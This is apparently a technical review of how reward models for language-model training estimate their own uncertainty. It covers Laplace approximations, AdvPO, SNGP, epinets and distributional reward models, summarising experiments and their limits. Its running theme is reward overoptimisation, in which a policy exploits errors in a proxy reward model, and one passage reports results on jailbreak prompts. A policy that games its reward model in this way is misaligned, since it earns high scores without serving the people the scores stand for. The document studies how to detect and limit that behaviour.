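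With the unpenalised proxy, the gold score began to fall at large n. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or the variance from the proxy score improved the gold score considerably. The two penalties worked about equally well, with perhaps a slight advantage for the variance. The penalty lowered proxy scores most at large n, which fits the expectation that heavily selected responses are the least familiar.

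An ensemble of ordinary proxies also clearly beat a single one, and adding Laplace-LoRA to each member improved the ensemble further. The combined penalty averages the members' own variances as if their errors were independent. It leaves out the disagreement between members, and including it might have helped more.

The proxy was very small, and the gold labels contained no noise. Yang and colleagues conclude that the benefit extends to reinforcement learning, but they present results only for best-of-n.

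A more recent comparison of Bayesian adapters, *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable to Laplace-LoRA, though it tested question answering rather than reward modelling. Laplace-LoRA's performance varied across datasets, and it needed far more memory than the alternatives as the backbone grew. It also did poorly when the model had to choose its own training examples ten at a time, perhaps because so few examples give a bad estimate of the curvature. Methods that learn the spread of the weights during training did better overall.

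Samplawski and colleagues found that Bayesian adapters helped mainly when training data were scarce. On one dataset, the advantage disappeared as the training set grew. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's outputs by one fitted constant, often matched the Bayesian methods at making confidence agree with accuracy. But it would not help a reward model penalise unfamiliar responses, because dividing every score by the same number leaves their order unchanged, so best-of-n would select the same response.

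### Optimising against the worst plausible head

A last-layer estimate can also be used without subtracting a penalty from each response's score. AdvPO, the method in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024), trains a policy against the least favourable head that is plausible given the data.

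AdvPO starts from an uncertainty estimate that resembles u:

U = b√(eᵀM⁻¹e), with M = λI + Σ e eᵀ.

Here e is the list of last-layer features, and b sets the width of the confidence region. For a trained reward model, M⁻¹ is computed only once. With 4,096 features, each estimate then takes about 17 million multiplications, a tiny fraction of the computation in one run through the backbone. Assuming an infinitely wide network, Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error of the score is at most U plus a constant. They also argue that pretraining makes the features general, so most of the error lies in the head, which learns only from the preference data.

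The sum in M runs over the features of individual responses, not over differences within pairs, which matters when both responses share a feature. In the version of the earlier example where every response contains one joke, the chosen responses have features (1, 1) and the rejected ones (0, 1). The labels contain no information about the value of a joke, so the matrix of differences correctly gives (0, 1) an uncertainty of 1. AdvPO's matrix gives it 0.099 before multiplying by b, because jokes are common in the data. U therefore measures how familiar a response's features are, which can differ from how well the comparisons determine its score.

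For training, AdvPO considers every head φ in the confidence region around the trained head. It looks for the policy whose average reward, minus the average reward of a set of reference responses, is highest under the worst of those heads. The reference responses can be the ones that annotators chose, for example. If g is the average of the policy's features minus the average of the references' features, the worst case has a simple form:

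φ_trainedᵀg − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g).

AdvPO also applies the usual KL penalty. Its uncertainty penalty depends on the average features, which makes it milder than a separate penalty for each response. For example, if half of a policy's responses deviate from the references by (0, 1) and half by (0, −1), a penalty on each deviation would treat all of them as uncertain. AdvPO subtracts nothing because the average deviation is zero. The reasoning is that the same head must score every response, and any head that undervalues half of them overvalues the other half. Excessive caution can stop a policy from improving, so a milder penalty may help, but it can also miss unreliable scores on different prompts when their deviations cancel out.

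Zhang and colleagues first tested the estimate with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy. During ordinary reinforcement learning, U rose as the gap between proxy and gold scores widened. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well, especially on summaries. Zhang and colleagues chose this ensemble to match the single proxy's total size, but its members were also weaker reward models, so its worse result may not be due to how it estimates uncertainty. Both U and the gap also tend to grow during training, so they could correlate even if U can't pick out the bad responses at a given moment.

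They then trained reward models on human preferences and compared the resulting policies in pairs. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, in both orders, and people decided the cases where its two verdicts conflicted or it called a tie. The table shows AdvPO's results on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 summarisation prompts. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| AdvPO compared with | Dialogue: wins / losses | Summaries: wins / losses |
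|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 31% / 20% | 75% / 18% |
| Reference responses, no uncertainty | 35.5% / 25% | 55% / 39% |
| Uncertainty, no reference responses | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |

Much of the improvement on summaries came from the dataset's high-quality reference responses. The second row isolates the contribution of uncertainty. AdvPO was ahead on both tasks, but with so few prompts neither lead is statistically significant by itself. The theory also does not determine b in practice, so Zhang and colleagues tried four values and chose one that kept uncertainty stable late in training and gave a high reward on held-out prompts.

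*RewardUQ* and AdvPO measure a response's familiarity against the preference data, but a developer can also measure it against the original policy's responses. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises a response by its distance from a reference point in the reward model's feature space. It scales this distance using the covariance of the features of the original policy's responses, so a deviation counts for more in directions where those responses vary little. This assumes that the reward model is reliable on the kinds of responses the original policy usually produces, even if annotators never compared any like them.

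### Making distance in feature space meaningful

All of these last-layer estimates fail if the backbone represents an unfamiliar response as similar to familiar ones. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) notes that ordinary training often does not preserve meaningful distances between inputs. A network trained only to tell classes apart can discard any difference that doesn't help it do so, including differences between its training data and new inputs.

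The paper's remedy is the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, or SNGP, which changes both the hidden layers and the output layer. Spectral normalisation limits a weight matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. This helps in residual networks, where each layer adds a correction f(x) to its input x. If f can change by at most half as much as x does, two inputs that are one unit apart end up between 0.5 and 1.5 units apart, so the layer can't merge them. The guarantee weakens with depth, since ten such layers could shrink the distance to about a thousandth of its original size.

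The output layer is an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose predictions depend on how similar an input is to each training example. It passes the features h through a large set of random cosines, cos(Wh + b), where W and b are drawn at random and then kept fixed, and applies a Bayesian linear head to the result. If the entries of W come from a standard Gaussian, two inputs whose features are a distance d apart have a similarity of approximately exp(−d²/2), which is 0.61 at d = 1 and 0.01 at d = 3. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) describes the resulting variance as growing with distance from the training data in feature space.

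The cosines also limit how much a policy can raise its score by exaggerating a feature, because they stay between −1 and 1 however large the feature becomes. Once a response is far from every training example, its uncertainty returns to the level of the prior and its score stops growing.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, applied SNGP to preference data. Their model reads two responses together and predicts the difference in reward directly. They argue that uncertainty about a single Bradley-Terry score is ill-defined because the score's zero point is arbitrary. Predicting the difference avoids this problem, but so does subtracting two ordinary scores. Reading responses in pairs also takes more computation, since comparing every pair of four responses in both orders takes 12 runs of the model, and doing the same for 16 responses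 takes 240.

The model divides its predicted difference by

√(1 + a × variance),

where a is a fixed scale and the variance comes from the Bayesian head. With no variance, the prediction stays as it is. As the variance grows, the predicted probability moves towards 0.5. Xu and colleagues treat the undivided difference as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty and the divisor as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

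Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,766 preference pairs. After two passes through the data, they froze the weights and made a third pass to compute the covariance. The model was right on 79.3 per cent of held-out pairs, compared with 80.1 per cent for the same design with an ordinary head, so adding the uncertainty estimate reduced accuracy only slightly. The divisor was larger on average for two public benchmarks than for the training dataset, and predictions with larger divisors were more often wrong. They used the uncertainty estimate to decide which pairs to send to a stronger judge.

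It is less clear that distances in the network reflected meaningful differences between texts, as the theory requires. Xu and colleagues applied spectral normalisation only to the linear output layer of each transformer block, which does not guarantee that the rest of the block preserves distance. Even if the whole network preserved distance perfectly, it would only preserve the distances between the model's input representations, and adding a single "not" can reverse an answer's meaning while barely changing its representation.

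*Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) notes that SNGP, a distance-aware method that uses a single model, does not capture uncertainty about the network's parameters, which an ensemble does capture. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) says that SNGP detects out-of-distribution inputs as well as an ensemble with about as much compute as one run, but misses the uncertainty between different solutions that training could have reached. For example, one training run might produce a reward model that relies on length and another might produce one that relies on tone, but SNGP measures distance only in the features learned in its own run.

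### Predicting the uncertainty directly

A network can also learn to output its uncertainty as a second number, without a curvature matrix. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) does this with a method called variational in-context reward modelling. The user puts several preference pairs into the prompt as demonstrations, and the model scores new responses by the standard those pairs suggest. The method assumes that the backbone can infer this standard from the demonstrations and reflect it in the features of the new responses.

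For each response, the model outputs a utility and a confidence. The difference between two utilities gives a mean preference probability μ through the usual sigmoid formula. The two confidences, after a transformation that makes them positive, add up with 1 to give a concentration τ. Together they define a Beta distribution over the true preference probability, with a standard deviation of

√(μ(1 − μ)/(τ + 1)).

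If μ is 0.7, the standard deviation is 0.14 with τ at 10 and 0.05 with τ at 100.

The training loss rewards a distribution that makes the observed label likely, and penalises its KL divergence from a uniform distribution. The penalty has weight λ/N, where λ is now a constant that the developer chooses and N is the number of demonstrations. Hong and colleagues prove that the loss for a single pair is lowest at

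τ = 2 + N/λ and μ = (1 + N/λ)/(2 + N/λ).

With λ at 0.1, the optimal τ is 12 and the optimal μ is 0.92 after one demonstration, rising to 162 and 0.99 after 16. An ordinary Bradley-Terry loss has no finite optimum because it keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows.

Hong and colleagues present this as protection against overoptimisation. It keeps predictions on the training pairs from becoming extreme, but the theorem does not cover responses unlike those pairs, where damaging errors are most likely. The best value of τ also depends only on N and λ, so it is the same for easy and hard pairs. The algebra gives the same value even if annotators disagree about a pair, and only μ changes. The loss therefore trains τ to reflect the number of demonstrations and does not require it to fall when a response is unfamiliar.

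The experiments mainly test the mean. With a 4-billion-parameter backbone, accuracy on RM-Bench, a set of difficult comparisons, rose from 60.5 per cent with one demonstration to 70.8 per cent with 64. A conventional reward model scored 70.2 per cent without demonstrations. Unlike the conventional model, the new model can change standards without retraining. When Hong and colleagues reversed the labels in some of the demonstrations, the model reversed a similar share of its decisions. In a separate label-reversal test with 32 demonstrations, the average gap between the share of labels reversed and the share of decisions reversed was 0.10 with the KL penalty and 0.25 without it.

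They also trained a small model on mathematics problems, using each response's utility multiplied by its transformed confidence as the reward. The model then solved 53.8 per cent of a standard test set, compared with 51.4 per cent after training with a conventional reward model. But the two reward models had different backbones, and no run used the utility alone, so the comparison doesn't show whether including the confidence helped.

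## How does an epistemic neural network represent ignorance?

An ensemble and a Laplace approximation both replace one reward function with many that fit the data about equally well. An epistemic neural network does this through an extra input. An ordinary reward model computes f(x), where x is a prompt and response. An epistemic neural network computes f(x, z), where z is a random number, or a list of them, called the epistemic index. Each value of z gives a complete reward function that can score any response. If a response's score varies with z, more data might settle what the score should be.

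Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, proposed this definition as a common form for existing methods. A five-member ensemble fits it if z is a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and f(x, z) is the score from member z. With Monte Carlo dropout, z is the random mask. For a linear head with a Laplace approximation, z is a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers, and

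f(x, z) = (θ + Lz)ᵀφ(x),

where L is a matrix with LLᵀ = H⁻¹, which gives the weights the required covariance. An ordinary network is the case in which z has no effect.

All these methods amount to drawing random weights for one network, but the definition also allows networks that work differently. For example, a linear reward function with no constant term gives a score of zero when every feature is zero, whatever its weights. Adding a multiple of a random z makes that score random. Because the definition allows such additions, a small separate network can supply the uncertainty for a large one.

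### Why joint predictions matter

A marginal prediction gives the probability of one label. A joint prediction gives the probability of a combination of labels on several inputs. An epistemic neural network computes it as

P(y₁, …, yₙ) = average over z of P(y₁ | x₁, z) × … × P(yₙ | xₙ, z).

The same z applies to every factor in the product, because a single reward function scores all the inputs.

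Suppose two preference pairs come from different prompts, and in each pair the responses differ only in that one contains a joke. Two reward models each give the joking response a 0.5 chance of winning each pair, averaged over the epistemic index z. In the first model, every z gives 0.5, as it should if annotators are evenly divided. In the second, half the values of z give 0.9 for both pairs and half give 0.1, because the model has not learned whether people like jokes. The probability that the joking response wins both pairs is therefore 0.25 under the first model and 0.41 under the second.

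| Labels on the two pairs | Annotators divided | Value of jokes unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The joke wins both | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| The joke wins only the first | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| The joke wins only the second | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| The joke loses both | 0.25 | 0.41 |

Once an annotator has preferred the joke in the first pair, the probability that the joke in the second pair also wins stays at 0.5 if annotators are divided, but rises to 0.41/0.5 = 0.82 if the value of jokes is unknown.

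The spread over z on either pair would distinguish these two models. Joint predictions also show which inputs' predictions a label would change. Suppose the second pair differs in formality instead, and half the values of z again give 0.9 and half 0.1. If the values of z that favour jokes also favour formality, the right-hand column still applies. If the two preferences vary independently, all four combinations have probability 0.25, and a label about jokes leaves the prediction about formality at 0.5. The spread on each pair is the same in both cases.

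In *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021), Wen, Osband and colleagues proved that a broad class of decision problems requires accurate joint predictions. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) gives a simple example, which works like a row of slot machines where all but one pay out at random half the time. The remaining machine either always pays or never pays, with equal probability. The best strategy is to try that machine once, then keep playing it if it pays. The marginal prediction is the same for every machine, a 0.5 chance of paying on the next try, so an agent needs joint predictions to identify the right one. Over two tries, the chance of two payouts is 0.5 for that machine and 0.25 for the others.

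Osband, Wen and colleagues also prove that, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, a decision based on a joint prediction falls short of the best possible expected reward by at most √(2 × KL), where KL is the divergence of the prediction from the correct one. If the divergence is 0.02 nats, the shortfall is at most 0.2. They also prove that perfect marginal predictions can lead to decisions no better than random guesses. The loss in their example is fairly small, however, since with ten labels a random guess earns 0.9 on average when the best choice earns 1.

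### The parts of an epinet

Full ensembles can produce good joint predictions, but they need many members. Osband, Wen and colleagues proposed a cheaper design called the epinet, a small network added to an ordinary one:

f(x, z) = μ(x) + σ_L(φ(x), z) + σ_P(φ(x), z).

The base network μ is the ordinary model, which in a reward model is the backbone and its head. The features φ(x) usually come from the base network's last hidden layer. The epinet consists of a learnable part σ_L and a prior part σ_P. Both take the features and the index as input, but σ_P keeps its random initial weights throughout training.

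A "stop gradient" separates the epinet from the base network. Training treats φ(x) as a constant input to the epinet, so the epinet's errors do not change the base network's weights through φ(x). The base network can still learn through its own output μ(x). Osband, Wen and colleagues found that this separation more reliably produced models that performed well on new data.

The index is typically a list of 8 to 30 independent Gaussian numbers. In the basic design, the learnable part is a small network g that outputs a list of the same length, which the epinet multiplies by z entry by entry and adds up. The prior part does the same with a fixed network p. If z is all zeros, both parts vanish and the base score remains. If g and p depended only on the features, the score would have a Gaussian distribution around μ(x) with variance

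Σ (gᵢ + pᵢ)².

The spread would then be zero wherever g had learned to equal −p. In practice g also takes z as an input, so the distribution can have other shapes.

Sampling takes little compute because the backbone does not depend on z. The backbone runs once, and only the epinet runs again for each new index. With 4,096 features, an index of ten numbers and two hidden layers of 50 units, the epinet's learnable and prior parts have about 420,000 weights in total. Drawing 1,000 scores therefore takes about 420 million multiplications, while a 7-billion-parameter backbone performs about 7 billion for every token of the response.

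### How training cancels the prior

The fixed random part comes from *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018). They added a different fixed random function to each ensemble member and trained the rest of the member so that the sum fitted the data. Without such a prior, members can agree even on inputs unlike any in their training data. For example, if every observed reward is zero, they may all learn to predict zero everywhere.

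An epinet's learnable part starts close to zero, so at first its scores vary with z because of the prior. Each training step draws several values of z and lowers the ordinary loss for each. Because the scores for every z have to fit the same labels, the learnable part comes to offset the prior on the training inputs and on inputs with similar features. Fitting the labels doesn't require this on other inputs, and a penalty on large weights discourages unneeded changes, so the prior still makes the scores there vary with z.

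The simplest case has one unknown number and n noisy measurements y₁, …, yₙ of it, each with a noise variance of 1. One ensemble member has a fixed prior value p, drawn from a standard Gaussian, and learns the value g that minimises

Σ (yᵢ − p − g)² + g².

The solution is p + g = (Σ yᵢ + p)/(n + 1). With no measurements, the member's estimate is p, and the standard deviation across members is 1. With 100 measurements, the prior contributes only p/101, and the standard deviation is about 0.01.

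That is too small. Noise in the measurements leaves some doubt about the average, so the correct Bayesian value is √(1/101), or about 0.10. Adding separate random noise to each measurement for each member makes the variance across members (n + 1)/(n + 1)², or 1/(n + 1), which is correct. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proved that prior functions with this added noise reproduce exact Bayesian inference for linear models with Gaussian noise.

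Osband, Wen and colleagues extended the proof to a linear epinet whose index has very many dimensions. They give each measurement a fixed random direction, and its noise for a given index z depends on how far z points in that direction. The noise on different measurements is nearly independent only if their directions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in D dimensions is typically about 1/√D, which is still 0.32 when D is 10.

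For classification, a similar method leaves out a different random subset of the data for each z. Osband, Wen and colleagues did not use it in their main tests, and noted that image benchmarks have very little label noise. Preference data have much more label noise, so a reward model trained without this method could become too certain about questions with a moderate number of noisy labels.

*RewardUQ* preserves the initial variation in another way, with a penalty that keeps each head near its initial weights. This kind of penalty is equivalent to a fixed prior function for linear models with Gaussian noise, but Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer found that the prior function worked significantly better for deep reinforcement learning. They suggested that prior beliefs are easier to express about a network's few outputs than about its many weights. A separate prior also lets the developer choose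 initial weights that make training work well.

The developer has to choose the prior's size, which determines how widely the network's predictions vary far from the training data. In Osband, Wen and colleagues' tests on small artificial problems, joint predictions got worse when the prior was too small or too large.

### The original tests

Those artificial problems came from *The Neural Testbed* (2021), a benchmark in which small random neural networks generate the labels. Osband, Wen and colleagues compared the epinet with ordinary networks, ensembles, dropout and several other Bayesian methods. After tuning, all of them predicted single labels about equally well. But the epinet was much better than an ensemble of 100 networks at predicting ten labels jointly, although the whole model was less than twice the size of one network.

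A larger test used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The base networks were ResNets, image classifiers with 50 to 200 layers, already trained for 90 passes through the data. They stayed fixed while an epinet with a 30-number index was trained on top for 9 passes. The epinet was compared mainly with an ensemble of up to 100 separately trained 50-layer ResNets.

The epinet hardly changed the accuracy of single predictions, but its joint predictions were far better than those of the 100-member ensemble. The model had fewer parameters than two ensemble members combined. Even drawing 1,000 index samples per image took less than half of the total computation. The epinet also beat dropout and SNGP, the distance-aware method, whose joint predictions were worse than those of a ten-member ensemble.

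The choice of test inputs affects what the result means. Labels for ten unrelated images are almost independent, so joint predictions for them reveal little. The researchers therefore took two images at a time and drew ten inputs from them, with repeats. Suppose a network gives two classes a probability of 0.5 each for an image that appears five times. Treating the copies as independent gives the correct combination of labels a probability of 1/32, for a loss of 3.5 nats. A model that links the copies can give it a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 nats.

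A model can therefore gain a lot just by representing that copies of one image share a label. Osband, Wen and colleagues got similar results when they cropped and flipped the copies, but these were still versions of the same photograph. Predicting how a label on one response bears on a different response is harder. Annotators may also disagree about the same pair, so with preference data it would be wrong to assume that repeated labels always match.

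### Fine-tuning BERT with fewer labels

Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, tested whether an epinet could choose useful training examples for a language model. They used BERT, an early language model with just over 100 million parameters, on the eight classification tasks of the GLUE benchmark. In the largest task, MNLI, the model classifies how the meanings of two sentences are related.

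At each step, the method examined 40 random unlabelled examples, selected four and trained on their labels. One version selected the examples whose predicted probabilities varied most with z. Another used mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions for each z. In the joke example, the mutual information is 0.69 − 0.33 = 0.37 nats if the value of jokes is unknown and zero if annotators are divided. The two versions performed almost identically.

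The baseline was an ordinary BERT trained on random subsets of the data, with the training settings tuned separately for each subset size. On average, the epinet matched the baseline's full-dataset accuracy with half as many labels. Selecting examples by the entropy of an ordinary BERT's prediction, or by how close the probabilities of its two most likely classes were, never matched that accuracy on MNLI. Dropout and a ten-member ensemble also saved many labels but needed more computation.

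Most of the benefit came from selecting the data. With random selection, BERT with an epinet often failed to match the baseline's final accuracy, and in a fully tuned comparison on MNLI the two were indistinguishable. However, the epinet also beat the baseline when it selected examples by the entropy of its average prediction, which does not separate ignorance from ambiguity. Osband, Asghari and colleagues explained that MNLI has little label noise, so when a prediction is uncertain, the model usually hasn't learned the example yet. The epinet may therefore not save as many labels on preference data, where predictions are often uncertain because the example is ambiguous.

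### Where the design is used now

These experiments used models small by current standards, but the approach is still in use. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) and *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used epistemic neural networks as reward models to choose which responses to compare. Both used sets of small heads on a shared backbone, with a whole number as the index, instead of an epinet with a Gaussian index. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also selects preference data with an epistemic reward model.

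Epinets appear mostly outside reward modeling. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) uses one to select training examples, and *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (2025) uses one to guide exploration. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on the epinet's fixed prior to keep predictions conservative where data are sparse. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) adds a separate output for noise in the data, so the epinet has to represent only ignorance.

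### Differences that the features discard

An epinet whose only input is the backbone's features cannot distinguish between responses with the same features, and neither can a Gaussian over the last layer. If a sound argument and a fallacious one have identical features, the predicted probability that the sound one wins is exactly 0.5 for every z, as it would be for a true tie. A method that selects pairs by how much their predictions vary with z would never select this pair for labelling, even though a label could reveal the problem.

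The ImageNet design partly answers this objection. Its prior included small random networks that took the image itself as input, so two images with the same features could receive different prior values. But the learnable part received only the features, so it could not cancel the prior for both images, however many labels it was trained on. The remaining spread would correctly indicate that the features were missing something, but more labels would not remove that spread unless the features changed.

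It is harder to do the same for text, because a small random network that processed the words directly would probably respond to differences in wording even when the meaning was the same. In the BERT experiments, the prior took only the last hidden layer as input. An epinet, as defined, can also use earlier layers, which may contain information that is lost by the last one.

Another option is to keep training the backbone, as the BERT experiments did through the base network's output. Training on new labels can then create features that distinguish responses that previously looked the same. But the epinet's spread still depends on the backbone's current features. Dwaracherla and colleagues acknowledged that their reward models had this limitation, and Asghari and colleagues listed modelling uncertainty deeper in the network as future work.

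*RewardUQ* suggests that this limitation matters in practice, although it tested ensembles of heads and Bayesian linear heads, not epinets. Starting from general-purpose language models, these fixed-backbone methods did worse than LoRA ensembles, which can change the features. They did better with backbones that other developers had already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. But if that fine-tuning removed information about a difference that matters to people from the backbone's features, no head can detect that difference.

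## Can a model's ignorance be separated from disagreement among annotators?

An ensemble gives several predicted probabilities for the same preference pair. A standard calculation can always divide their combined uncertainty into an aleatoric part and an epistemic part, but whether these correspond to annotator disagreement and the model's ignorance depends on the form of the reward model and how developers collect the labels.

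### Splitting the entropy

Entropy measures how unpredictable a label is. If the predicted probability that response A wins is p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This equals 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.29 bits at 0.95 or 0.05, and zero if the outcome is certain. The ensemble's total uncertainty is the entropy of its average prediction, which splits exactly:

H(average prediction) = average of the members' entropies + mutual information between label and member.

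The average entropy is the aleatoric part, the randomness that remains within each member's own prediction. The mutual information, which Osband and colleagues used to select training examples, is the epistemic part. It measures how much less uncertain the label would be, on average, if one knew which member was right. Two ensembles with the same average prediction of 0.5 can divide their total very differently:

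| Members' predictions | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Half 0.95, half 0.05 | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

*RewardUQ* also gives a version based on variance, in which total uncertainty is the average of p(1 − p) over the members plus the variance of their predictions. For the divided ensemble, that is 0.0475 + 0.2025 = 0.25, so the epistemic share is 81 per cent instead of 71. Because the share depends on which version is used, its exact value means little by itself.

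The aleatoric part also doesn't predict how much disagreement further labels would reveal, because it is computed from the members' current predictions, at least half of which must be wrong. If annotators are evenly split on the pair, more labels will move every member to 0.5, and the aleatoric part will rise from 0.29 bits to 1 bit.

### A mean and a variance for each response

In the Bradley-Terry model, each response has one fixed score, and all the randomness lies in the annotator's choice. Some reward models instead give each response a whole distribution of scores, usually a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Two heads on the same backbone can output the two numbers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trained such a model on ordinary preference pairs with the formula

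P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. The loss has the same form as before. If the means are 2 and 1 and both standard deviations are 1, A wins with probability 0.76. If both standard deviations are 3, the probability falls to 0.59.

The labels don't include a response's standard deviation σ, so the network has to infer it from how consistently the response wins. Suppose a response has a mean of 0 and is compared with a weak rival with a mean of −3 and a strong one with a mean of 3, both with a σ of 1. If the response's own σ is 1, it beats the weak rival 98 per cent of the time and the strong one 2 per cent of the time. If its σ is 4, it beats them 77 and 23 per cent of the time, respectively. Distinguishing these cases requires comparisons with rivals of different quality. When each response appears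 in only one pair, the network has to pool evidence from responses that it represents as similar.

Even unlimited pairs can't determine the scale of the means and standard deviations. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. This alone is harmless, since it doesn't change which response has the highest μ − σ. But annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so the multiplier could differ from prompt to prompt. If annotators split evenly on every pair of answers to a prompt, the labels are the same whether the answers are equally good, with a small σ, or people feel strongly in opposite directions, with a large σ.

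Judging responses one at a time removes this freedom. Fang and colleagues add two yes-or-no labels to each response, recording whether its quality clears a low bar and whether it clears a high bar. Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1. If a response clears the low bar with probability 0.84 and the high bar with probability 0.16, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the probabilities are 0.69 and 0.31, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

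They trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on a dataset with several votes per pair, using a language model to supply the extra labels. On RewardBench, a set of response pairs with a known better answer, one version was right 80.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.7 per cent for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and 73.2 per cent for a mean-and-variance model without the extra labels. On another benchmark of human preferences, the new model scored 58.2 per cent and the Bradley-Terry model 59.3 per cent. None of the baselines received the extra labels, so some of the gain on RewardBench may come from having more information about quality. Because the labels came from a language model, σ partly reflects how hard that model's scores are to predict, which is different from how much people disagree.

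### Hidden context

A large σ means that a response wins and loses inconsistently. This can happen when an annotator clicks carelessly, when two annotators have different values, or when the choice depends on a fact that the reward model never receives. Siththaranjan and colleagues call all of these hidden context, meaning anything that affects the label but is missing from the model's input. They state that their variance does not represent uncertainty from limited data and need not shrink to zero even with infinite data.

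Their main test used a dataset in which the hidden context was known. Anthropic had asked annotators to choose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves together doesn't learn which instruction applied to a given pair. To measure the effect, Siththaranjan and colleagues used

r² = variance of μ across responses / (variance of μ across responses + average σ²),

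which is 1 if hidden context plays no part. It was 0.89 for a model trained only on the helpfulness half, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for the two combined. A second version of the method, which replaces the Gaussian with probabilities for a fixed list of scores, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture. But they put the helpfulness data at 0.89 and 0.63, so r² is useful for comparing datasets under one method and says little in absolute terms.

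They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to extract harmful answers from a chatbot. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above a safe one for 25.1 per cent of these prompts. Many such responses are both helpful and harmful, so their scores should have a wide distribution. Ranking responses by the 1st percentile of that distribution instead of the mean cut the rate to 20.3 per cent with the Gaussian version and 13.4 per cent with the other version. Both versions were about 66 per cent accurate on ordinary helpfulness comparisons, compared with 68.2 per cent for the ordinary model.

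### Variances that also react to unfamiliar text

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model that learns its variance from ratings instead of preference pairs. Its training data score each response on several attributes, such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity, and the model outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each. The aleatoric estimate is the sum of the variances. For the epistemic estimate, Lou and colleagues trained three such models and took the largest gap between their scores for the same response.

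They tried two losses. The first is the squared distance between the rating R and a score drawn from the predicted Gaussian. Its average is (μ − R)² + σ², which is lowest when σ is zero, and in practice σ shrank to about 0.01. The second, maximum likelihood, makes the observed rating as probable as possible. Its best σ² is the average squared distance between μ and the ratings of responses that the model does not distinguish. If half of those ratings are 2 and half are 4, μ is 3 and σ is 1. These values are the same whether raters disagreed about each response or the responses differed in a way that the model did not detect.

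The original reward model scored 84.4 on RewardBench. Starting from that model, the squared-distance version reached 89.9, the maximum-likelihood version 87.6, and a version with no variance 88.3. The maximum-likelihood version, which had the meaningful variances, was therefore slightly less accurate than the version without any.

Lou and colleagues tested the estimates on out-of-distribution inputs, using multiplication problems with large random numbers. The gap between the three models was much larger than on training examples, as it should be for an epistemic estimate. But the supposedly aleatoric variance rose too, even though a product has one right answer and people who checked it would have little to disagree about. The variance head was apparently reacting to unfamiliar text. The test was very small, since the paper lists only three multiplication problems and three ordinary conversations.

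Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) return to preference pairs in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*. Their model, PURM, draws a score for each response from that response's Gaussian, applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the difference between the two scores, and averages the result over many draws. A wider Gaussian pulls the average towards 0.5. This lowers the loss on pairs the model gets wrong and raises it on pairs it gets right, so training widens the distributions where the model makes mistakes, whatever their cause.

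PURM estimates uncertainty by measuring how much a response's distribution overlaps with those of many other responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, and taking the average, rather than by using σ directly. With an 8-billion-parameter backbone, PURM was right on 84.2 per cent of RewardBench pairs, compared with 82.9 per cent for an ordinary reward model and 84.8 per cent for the average of five.

Sun and colleagues tested aleatoric uncertainty by reversing a growing share of the training labels. PURM's estimate rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell as more of the labels agreed on the reversed preference. To test epistemic uncertainty, they compared PURM's estimates on ordinary chat with those on mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text. The estimates were higher on the unfamiliar material. The spread of a five-member ensemble followed neither pattern.

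The ensemble's spread is supposed to measure the model's ignorance, so it should have risen on unfamiliar text, but it stayed flat. Its failure to track randomly reversed labels is mostly not a fault, because those reversals are noise. PURM's single number rose in both tests, so a developer who sees a high value cannot tell whether unfamiliar text or reversed labels caused it.

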